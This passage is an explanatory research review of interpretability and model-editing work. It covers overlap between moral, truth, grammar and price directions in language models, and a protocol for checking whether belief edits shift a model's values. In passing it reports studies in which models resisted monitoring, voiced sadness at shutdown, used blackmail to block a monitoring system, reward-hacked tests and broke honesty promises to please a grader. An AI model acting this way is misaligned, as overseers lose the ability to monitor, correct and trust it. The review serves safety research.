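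| The model's answers change, but a later probe's reading doesn't | The probe corrects for an influence that the answers keep, or only the response style changed | Ask for the same judgment in several formats |
| A cross-effect of similar size and the same sign whether the direction is added or subtracted | General disruption of the model | Compare with random directions that disrupt the output equally |

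## What the tests find for moral value, truth and sentiment

Cho and colleagues ran the most complete set of tests on moral value, measuring ratings, projections and the effects of interventions for the same concepts. But they compared moral value with grammar and price, and did not extract a truth direction. Researchers have run only parts of these tests on the pair of truth and moral value.

### Sentences that cross morality with grammar and price

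Cho and colleagues started with 17 sentences about acts that range from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. To vary grammar, they wrote each sentence in four versions, from no errors to four or more. "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" became "I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients". To vary price, they kept the grammar correct and added an object at one of four price levels. For example, the seller of counterfeit medication might stand next to a $25 wall clock from IKEA or a $1,599 wall clock. The grammar set and the price set each have 68 sentences.

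People easily distinguished the concepts. One group rated the first set of sentences for morality and another rated it for grammar, with about 41 raters per sentence, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.05. For the second set, the researchers used retail prices as the correct answer, and these also had a correlation of 0.05 with morality.

The models rated ten sentences at a time on a scale from −10 to 10. The table shows what their grammar and price ratings correlated with.

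| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and actual prices | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
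| GPT-5.4 Nano (closed) | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about terrible acts, but grammatical errors did not lower its moral ratings. In every chat model, moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with human moral ratings and at most 0.09 with human grammar ratings.

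Cho and colleagues write that large closed models did not show entangled behaviour. That is true of the largest ones, but two other closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, show it for price, and GPT-3.5, an older closed model, shows it for both grammar and price. GPT-OSS 120B is open and shows it for neither, so a model's ability seems to matter more than whether its weights are public. In every model whose price ratings had a correlation above 0.8 with actual prices, those ratings had a correlation of 0.14 or less with morality. Part of this is arithmetic, because when two quantities are unrelated, the squares of a rating's correlations with them can't sum to more than 1. If the correlation with price is 0.95, the correlation with morality can be at most 0.31. At 0.81 for price, the limit is 0.59, and Gemma 3 27B was far below that.

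The effect also depends on the prompt. Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment on the models that had shown the effect, 11 for grammar and 19 for price. When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the grammar correlation was no longer significant in any of the 11, and the price correlation remained significant in only 4 of the 19. When the prompt defined economic value as the market price of the object in the sentence, the price correlation remained significant in 5 of the 19. This suggests that the original prompt had not made clear to some models whether to price the clock or the whole scene. Worked examples did not help, and they strengthened the grammar correlation in 10 of the 11 models.

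### What the projections add

For the internal test, Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each concept and projected the 68 sentences onto it. The grammar direction came from pairs such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday", and the price direction from pairs such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical projections peaked at 0.75 at layer 21. The asymmetry appeared here too, as moral projections depended only on morality, while grammatical projections depended on both concepts, and more on morality than on grammar.

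It is tempting to conclude that the model represents good deeds and good grammar as nearly the same thing, but projections onto writing directions can correlate strongly even when a model keeps two concepts perfectly separate. Suppose the writing directions for grammar and morality have a cosine of 0.6, and morality moves the activations three times as far as grammar does, which is plausible for a set that includes mass murder and missing articles. With g and m for the two concepts, the projections are

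onto the grammar direction: g + 1.8m

onto the moral direction: 3m + 0.6g

The grammar projection then has a correlation of 0.87 with morality and 0.49 with grammar, while the moral projection has a correlation of 0.98 with morality and 0.20 with grammar. This is the same asymmetry, and the two projections have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Later layers that use the exact reading directions would still recover both concepts without error.

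The price results show more clearly that projections alone can predict the wrong sign for a model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and economic projections was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. At layer 17, sentences about good deeds tended to project towards the cheap end of the price direction, yet the model rated the objects in them as more expensive. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B also had negative correlations in their middle layers. Either the later layers don't use this direction for price, or they undo the reversal.

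The price direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. When Cho and colleagues replaced brand names with generic phrases, such as "famous painting" for "Banksy painting", the highest correlation in Qwen2.5 7B rose to 0.78 and moved to layer 27. The old and new price directions had an average cosine of 0.45. The new direction still overlapped somewhat with morality, so familiarity with brands does not explain the overlap, but its size is hard to determine.

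The overlap appears before instruction training. Cho and colleagues found significant correlations between projections in the base versions of all three models, and in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B the correlations were about the same before and after instruction training. In Mistral-Small 24B, however, the correlation between morality and price at layer 18 differed by 1.31 between the two versions. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference that large means the sign flipped.

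### Flipping the moral direction

To test whether moral information causes the distorted ratings, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from a baseline of 0.20 in this experiment to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also became more accurate, and the results were similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change, so the intervention did not disrupt the models' ratings in general.

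This is good evidence that moral information interferes with judgments of truth and sentiment. It is weaker evidence about the moral direction itself, because only double ablation worked reliably, and double ablation makes a good deed look like an equally bad one along that direction.

Suppose the price rating is a sum of a price term and a moral term, and the moral term has strength b₁ + b₂, where b₁ passes through the ablated direction and b₂ reaches the answer by other routes. The interventions change its strength as follows:

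ordinary ablation: b₂

double ablation: b₂ − b₁

If all the moral influence passed through the direction, b₂ would be zero, and double ablation would turn b₁ into −b₁. The model would then price objects higher next to bad deeds, and its ratings would be no more accurate than before. In this simple account, accuracy improves only if b₂ is above zero, so that the reversed influence cancels some of the rest. A different ablation strength or set of sentences could change how well the two cancel.

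The moral ratings fit this account. On 464 moral scenarios from earlier research, double ablation lowered the correlation between Qwen's ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. A full reversal would have taken it to around −0.92. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may store moral value redundantly. Sentiment seems to be stored redundantly too. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that removing a direction for pleasantness from Qwen3-4B's activations lowered a new probe's AUROC for sentiment only from 0.909 to 0.907. Removing random directions caused smaller drops, so the pleasantness direction did carry information about sentiment, but plenty remained elsewhere in the activations.

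The interventions only partly support the asymmetry. Ablating the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected, and affected moral ratings less than ablating the moral direction affected grammar ratings. But ablating the price direction did not change price ratings, probably because they were already very inaccurate. We therefore can't tell whether an intervention that worked on price would affect moral judgment.

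### Morality or pleasantness?

Donating a kidney is morally better than attacking a crowd, and it is also more pleasant to read about. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate their original sentences for morality and pleasantness, the two ratings had a correlation that rounded to 1.00. Those sentences therefore can't show whether the models tested were responding to morality or pleasantness.

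The first control used morally neutral scenes, from a hot bath on a cold day to a decomposing rat behind a cupboard, crossed with the same levels of grammar and price. For grammar, the correlation with pleasantness was significant in only one of 11 models and averaged less than half the correlation with morality, but it was positive in all 11, so pleasantness may contribute a little. For price, the correlation with pleasantness was significant in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality.

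A second control paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. In one sentence, for example, a market trader has a terrible morning and still runs after an old man to return an overpayment. The pairing lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. With pleasantness held constant statistically, Qwen's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings at 0.30 and with its price ratings at 0.46.

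Cho and colleagues conclude that the effect reflects moral value rather than general pleasantness. The evidence for grammar mostly supports this. For price in Qwen2.5 7B, moral value and pleasantness both seem to matter, since pleasantness had a large effect when moral content was neutral and morality still had an effect when pleasantness was held constant. These are also tests of ratings, and Cho and colleagues did not extract a pleasantness direction and measure its overlap with the moral one.

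Other work on moral directions also leaves open whether they represent moral value or general emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson could not separate what the moral-foundation directions share from emotional charge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along such directions changes related psychological measures as well as moral behaviour, which would happen in either case. Comparing these directions with a sentiment direction would take little work, since Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction using just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

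### A shared axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) come closest to comparing truth and sentiment directly. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, they argue that models judge what is good and what is true along one "valence-assent axis".

One study asked eight models from four families to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The judgment axis was the first principal component of the activations at the last token before the answer. The study built a valence axis in the same way from questions about whether a word was positive or negative, and a truth axis from questions about whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. It then compared each of these with the judgment axis by correlating the projections of the same activations onto the two axes, and by correlating the entries of the two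 vectors, which is close to cosine similarity.

| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: vectors | Truth: projections | Truth: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the projections, which make the axes look almost identical. The vectors are much less alike, although they still overlap far more than random directions would. Both results can hold because activations just before a forced choice probably fall into two groups, one for each answer. Any two directions that separate the groups will then give similar scores, even if they otherwise differ considerably.

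Lu and colleagues compared truth and valence with the judgment axis but not with each other, and two vectors can each resemble a third without resembling one another. If their similarities to the third are a and b, their similarity to each other lies within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Qwen2.5 14B, this range runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the published figures are compatible with almost any angle between truth and valence.

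The axis may also track agreement rather than truth. In Gemma-2 9B, scores along it predicted the model's own answers about letter order perfectly, but predicted the correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.71. The model was right 51 percent of the time. In all three tasks that defined the axes, the affirmative answer also had the positive meaning ("support", "positive" or "right"). Asking whether a statement is false would separate agreement from truth, because a model that answers correctly would have to say yes to false statements. Lu and colleagues accept part of this point by calling one side of the axis "assent", and they predict that it matters little when a model just calculates 3 + 8.

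Lu and colleagues' steering results are harder to dismiss. Adding the judgment axis to the activations changed how all eight models rated the sentiment of news headlines. In Qwen2.5 14B, it changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". It also changed factual answers and the reasoning given for them. Under pressure to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model generated the argument that "i" comes before "h". An engineer who steers along an axis like this to change a model's stance on a policy could therefore also change its answers to factual questions. Lu and colleagues did not test whether steering along the truth axis changes value judgments.

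### Truth and moral value

Nobody appears to have published the cosine between a direction for factual truth and one for the moral value of acts, with both extracted from sentences that vary truth and moral value independently. Nobody appears to have published a causal inner product for the two either, and the single-token word pairs used in that test could not represent truth anyway. Additivity is also untested for this pair. There is at least some indirect evidence from probe transfer and steering.

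The most relevant probe result comes from Ying and colleagues, who found transfer between factual statements and statements about acceptable behaviour. A truth probe that ranks acceptable behaviour above unacceptable behaviour is detecting something related to moral value. But acceptable behaviour is probably also more common in text, and the two kinds of statement came from separate datasets, so the probe might have tracked plausibility.

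*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) scores texts that assert seven false facts along directions for traits such as evil, callousness and sycophancy. Some texts were written under an instruction to assert each claim without qualification, and others made the same claims in a more "immersive" way. The instructed texts scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts, while the immersive ones scored higher for evil and for callousness on three facts each. The scores therefore depend on how a text presents a falsehood, and a crossed set would have to control for this. Because all the texts assert falsehoods, the comparison can't show how a moral direction responds to truth.

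*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five steering methods to reduce hallucination in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the side effects on other behaviour, including answers to short moral dilemmas. The side effects of successful steering were mostly small, but some were large. Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer morally correct answers after one such intervention, even when the researchers applied it only to prompts that resembled the training data. Political views also shifted, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

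Hallucination is a loose stand-in for truth, however. In the experiments that produced these side effects, it meant contradicting the text in the prompt. Some of those texts contained deliberate falsehoods that the model had to repeat, so the steering partly pushed the model to defer to the prompt. The experiments also measured wrong answers to questions based on Wikipedia, which is a closer test of factual truth, but steering barely changed these in Gemma or Qwen. Siu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we can't tell from their results whether a side effect came from overlapping directions or from later computation.

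Steering has separated truth from at least one related concept, sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes steering Gemma-3 along a direction for each, where sycophancy meant dropping a correct answer after the user objected. Steering along the truth direction made answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in, while steering along the sycophancy direction made it give in much less often but hardly changed its accuracy. A test of truth and moral value could also steer along each direction and measure both effects, with the Salk and Booth sentences in place of the quiz questions and a rating of each act in place of the user's objection.

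## Editing a belief without shifting values

Suppose a new trial finds that a drug cures 30 percent of patients and harms the rest, while earlier studies had put the cure rate at 80 percent. An engineer edits a language model to believe the new figure, and the model stops recommending the drug. The recommendation could change whether the edit changed only this belief or also made the model more averse to harm.

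### Telling a value shift from a consequence of the new belief

Expected utility theory represents beliefs and values separately, with beliefs as probabilities and values as utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. An action's score is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose a cure has a utility of 10, harm has a utility of −5, and giving no drug scores 0. If the edit lowers the probability of a cure from 0.8 to 0.3, the drug's score falls from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5.

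| What the edit changes | P(cure) | U(cure) | U(harm) | Score of the drug | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 10 | −5 | 7 | yes |
| The belief | 0.3 | 10 | −5 | −0.5 | no |
| The value | 0.8 | 10 | −45 | −1 | no |
| Both | 0.3 | 10 | −2 | 1.6 | yes |

With the original utilities, the drug is worth giving only if the probability of a cure is above 1/3. A model with unchanged values should therefore stop recommending the drug after the edit. If the edit changes both the belief and the utilities, the model still recommends the drug, even though it now gives harm less than half its original weight. So the engineer can't determine whether the edit shifted the model's values by checking whether its advice changed.

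To test values alone, the engineer can state the facts in the prompt. If the prompt describes a patient who took a drug and recovered, the probability of a cure is 1 and the score is U(cure). The engineer asks the model to rank many such outcomes before and after the edit. The edited belief does not affect the ranking because the prompt already gives the outcome, so a change in the ranking suggests a change in values.

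A ranking gives only the order of the utilities. When U(harm) rises from −5 to −2, the model still prefers a cure to no treatment and no treatment to harm. Gambles with stated odds can reveal the size of the change. The engineer describes a treatment that cures with probability q and otherwise harms, and varies q until the model chooses it half the time. At that point

q / (1 − q) = −U(harm) / U(cure)

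so q is 1/3 with the original utilities and 1/6 if U(harm) is −2.

The model also has to accept the facts stated in the prompt. It may treat the edited drug's old cure rate as an error, so an invented drug is safer. The engineer should also ask the model to repeat the facts back. The prompt must describe the outcomes completely. If it doesn't mention literacy, a model that has just learned that libraries raise literacy may rank "the town builds a library" higher without any change in values.

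*Consciousness Cluster* reports a case where it is harder to tell a change in belief from a change in values. GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, was fine-tuned on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious while still identifying as an AI. Its outputs then expressed preferences that were not in the training data, including a dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a desire for more autonomy, and sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. These look like new values, but a commenter argued that they are obvious consequences of the new belief, since people widely think that conscious beings deserve moral consideration.

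To test this, one could ask the model, before and after training, how bad it is to shut down an AI that the prompt describes as conscious, and one it describes as not conscious. If both answers stay the same, the training changed only which description the model applies to itself. The study includes a comparison close to this. When a prompt told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after training, and more strongly. The original model therefore already associated consciousness with these preferences. But playing a conscious AI is different from accepting a stated fact, so the comparison doesn't establish whether training also changed the model's values.

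### How each kind of edit moves the activations

With activation steering, the engineer chooses the displacement, and so knows it exactly at the layer where it is added. But adding a general truth direction makes every statement the model processes look truer to it, including false ones. To change only a belief about one drug, the engineer would need a direction specific to that claim, or would have to steer only where the claim appears.

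Weight edits aim at single facts. One well-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one matrix W in a middle layer. For a prompt about the Space Needle, W multiplies a vector k that mainly represents the Space Needle, and the result Wk carries information such as its location. To insert a new fact about a subject with vector k\*, ROME finds an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

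W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how the entries of k vary together in ordinary text. For any other input k, the output of this step moves by

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The displacement always lies along the same line, and its size depends on how much k resembles k\*. Another subject for which the fraction is 0.1 receives a tenth of the intended displacement. The method chooses v\* to produce a particular answer, such as a city's name, so the displacement need not follow a general truth direction.

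*EvoEdit* (2025) lists three standard checks on such edits: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it does so for paraphrases, and whether unrelated knowledge stays the same. None of them measures values. Tests of general ability can't substitute for a test of values, since edits aimed at changing ethical behaviour had little effect on general knowledge and reasoning in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025).

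The third approach is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new claim as true, and the engineer trains the target model to predict them. The training can change weights throughout the network, so the displacement can differ between inputs.

Part of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations is the same on almost any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in their activations over the first few tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but steering the models with the average difference made them write text that resembled that data. When steered this way, a model trained on false baking facts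 answered an unrelated prompt with a method for baking cakes.

This constant displacement seems to be a form of overfitting. Removing it made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents greatly reduced the displacement, but one small Llama model then learned the false facts less well.

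Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to estimate the probability that two small Llama models assigned to simple statements. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the average gap in probability between true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on one of three false claims. Training on travel-booking dialogues left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. Truth probes refitted after training had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals. An engineer should therefore extract the truth direction again after such an edit instead of reusing the old one.

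### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by using causal tracing to locate facts in the network. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject until the model can no longer answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001.

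Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, reproduces correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

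These percentages need some care because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But ROME's success across layers also supports the main point, since an edit can succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. In a variant of the task that resembled tracing more closely, tracing predicted success to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

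An engineer who knows where a model represents truth, or along which direction, can't predict from that alone how a particular edit will affect the model's values.

### The effect that matters

The engineer needs to know how much the edit changes the model's value readings, at the strength actually used. For a small displacement Δ at one layer,

change in value reading ≈ r · J Δ

where r is the value's reading direction at a later layer and J, as before, stands for the layers in between. This is one entry of a cross-effect matrix, with an edit in place of a steered direction.

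We can split the displacement into a part along the truth direction s and a remainder e, so that Δ = a s + e. Then

change in value reading ≈ a (r · J s) + r · J e

Suppose moving the activations one unit along the truth direction raises the value reading by 0.5. An edit moves them 0.1 units along that direction, and the rest of the edit raises the reading by 0.6. The total change is 0.65, of which only 0.05 comes from the relation between truth and value. If truth and value were perfectly separable, the edit would still raise the reading by 0.6. The angle between a general truth direction and a moral direction is therefore useful only for the part of the edit that moves along the truth direction. For fine-tuning, adding these two effects is not enough, because training also changes the later layers, so the engineer has to measure the effect directly.

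Some edits move a claim's representation along the truth direction. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to false facts implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. An overlap between the truth and moral value directions could therefore affect the model's moral judgments about the edited claim. It matters less for judgments about other claims, because the edit need not make those look truer.

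An engineer who edits only beliefs needs to know only whether the edits change values. Influence in the other direction, such as the effect of moral value on grammar and price ratings in Cho and colleagues' experiments, is not a problem. The directions also don't need to be perpendicular. Additivity matters mainly when there are many edits, because ten small shifts in the same direction can add up to a large one.

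### The case for geometric tests

Geometric tests are still worth running because they take little compute. Once a researcher has extracted directions for 200 concepts, a computer can calculate the cosines for all 19,900 pairs almost instantly. Measuring the cross-effects would require running the model on many prompts, at several strengths, for every concept.

Activation measurements may also reveal problems in situations that the engineer didn't think to include in questions about values. If the later layers respond to a displacement in much the same way across prompts, its projection onto a value direction could predict effects on untested prompts. A model can also detect a test and give the answers the tester is looking for, but controlling its activations in this way is harder.

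Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence that measuring a model's internals can reveal things that questioning it does not. They asked an AI agent to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases when it had activation differences and could ask the models up to five questions, but in only 39 percent without activation differences, even with up to 50 questions.

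This is better evidence for measuring the displacement after an edit than for measuring the angle between truth and moral value beforehand. The agent also identified the topic of the training, not whether the training had changed the model's values. The method worked much less well when the fine-tuning data included an equal amount of ordinary text, as it would in careful training. In Raj's experiments, cosines predicted cross-effects only weakly. An engineer can use geometry to choose which values to test most thoroughly, but a small cosine is not a good reason to skip a test.

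### How deep implanted beliefs go

A test for value shifts is informative only if the edit really changed the belief. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They put each claim in the prompt, edited the weights with a newer method, AlphaEdit, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 web pages.

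Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but weight edits rarely carried over to such tasks. The fine-tuned models also kept most of the claims when a prompt told them that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the claims. Prompted models often abandoned the claims, even though truth probes had classified them as true in those models' activations too. A truth probe alone therefore cannot confirm that an edit worked.

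Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any of its other beliefs, since the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

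Fine-tuning can also make a model bring up the new claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues implanted false information about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked for help with emotional scenes in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model invented a doctor whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing Relyvrio's results. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a special marker reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. In a test of values, such an answer could look like a new concern for patients when only the topic has changed.

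### Values after a belief edit

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, come closest to measuring a model's values after editing ordinary facts. They used ROME to change ten facts in Llama3-8B, and its answers to yes-or-no questions about personality and values barely changed. They then had a language model read free-form answers from the original and edited versions on 135 topics and describe how they differed. On an average of 41 topics, a second language model could use the description to tell the two versions' new answers apart better than chance.

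A summary of these descriptions reports an "ethical drift", in which the edited model more often endorsed dominance and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The model also kept changing the subject to Albania, Belarus and the USSR, probably because one edit concerned Albania's capital, Tirana. No belief about a capital city justifies deception, so if the drift is real, it is not a proper consequence of the new beliefs. But Pope and colleagues tested the descriptions, not the themes in the summary. Each description combined several differences, so the second model may have recognised the edited version by its references to Albania rather than its ethics. The edits may also have damaged the model's writing in general. Still, the contrast with the yes-or-no questions is a good reason to include free-form answers in any test of values.

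In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a larger experiment on a belief that is itself close to a value. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in how tasks are scored. Reward hacking means exploiting such flaws, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run.

The model seemed to accept that reward hacking helps developers. It defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own examples. But it also misbehaved more often than before in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. This doesn't follow from the new belief, so it looks more like a side effect on values. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model may view the belief negatively. Using a smaller share of these documents in training did not remove the effect.

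Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. In earlier research, this kind of training had made models misbehave more generally, and they hoped that the new belief would prevent it. Instead, the belief increased misalignment, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

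However, another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, and a model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents about a model's intended values can change which values it adopts from identical later training. An edit that leaves values intact at first may therefore still change them when training continues.

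### Separating the belief from the training

If fine-tuning changes a model's values, the cause could be the new belief or the documents that taught it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell these apart by training two copies of the same model on matching documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader, the system that scores the model's work, rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

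| Version of OpenAI's o3, before safety training | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies reflects what the documents claimed. In the late version, most of that gap is what the belief should produce in a model that already wants the grader's approval. In the early version, both copies broke their promises much less often than the model had before training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient, whichever preference they attributed to the grader. Comparing only the two copies would not have revealed this shared effect, so the test must also include the unedited model.

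### A protocol for belief edits

The steps below apply these lessons to the drug example. The tolerance and results are invented.

1. **Define the claim and the tolerance.** The quantity to state in advance, as Joshi and colleagues advise, is the logarithm of −U(harm)/U(cure), which the engineer can calculate from the odds at which the model is indifferent. A tolerance of ±0.1 allows this ratio to change by about 10 percent, so the point of indifference may move from 33 percent to anywhere between 31 and 36 percent. The engineer should choose the tolerance according to how much change would matter in use, before seeing any results.

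2. **Write the value questions.** These should include rankings, gambles and free-form answers, all with stated facts. Some should concern medicine and others unrelated subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* is one reason for the range: *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that political shifts weakened with distance from the training topic but still affected a later task. Rewording the questions for the unedited model shows how much its answers vary without any edit.

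3. **Make the edited and control versions.** For fine-tuning, the engineer trains one copy to believe that the cure rate is 30 percent and another to believe that it is 80 percent. A third copy learns from similar documents that make no claim about the drug. The engineer repeats all of this several times with different random seeds.

4. **Check the belief.** The edited model should use the new cure rate in related tasks and keep it when challenged. Its advice about the drug should also change. If the belief didn't change, stable values are no evidence of a safe edit.

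5. **Check that the test can detect a value shift.** The engineer deliberately changes the values of another copy by about the tolerance and confirms that the questions reveal it. Tools for this exist, since *CounterMoral* (2026) applies model editing and fine-tuning to moral judgments.

6. **Look at the activations.** The engineer averages the difference between the edited and unedited models on ordinary text and projects it onto several value directions. Values with large projections get more questions.

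7. **Test for equivalence.** The engineer calculates the shift in each training run and a 90 percent confidence interval for the average. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the edit passes. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5 percent level, both an increase and a decrease at least as large as the tolerance.

A small or noisy experiment will often find no significant change even when values have shifted, so a nonsignificant result is not enough to pass an edit. Suppose five runs have an average shift of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The shift is far from significant, but the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.14, so the true shift could exceed the tolerance. With ten runs and the same average and spread, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.098, which is within the tolerance, so the edit passes. An interval entirely outside the tolerance shows a value shift. If the interval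 crosses the boundary, more runs are needed.

The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of questions. Jose and Stastny point out that pooling the answers from all runs can understate the variation between runs. Weight edits involve little randomness, so the engineer can edit many different facts and treat each as one observation. If the claim covers several values, every value has to pass.

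8. **Repeat the test when the model changes.** The result covers one edit at one strength. The engineer should run the value questions again after further edits or training, even if the first edit passed.
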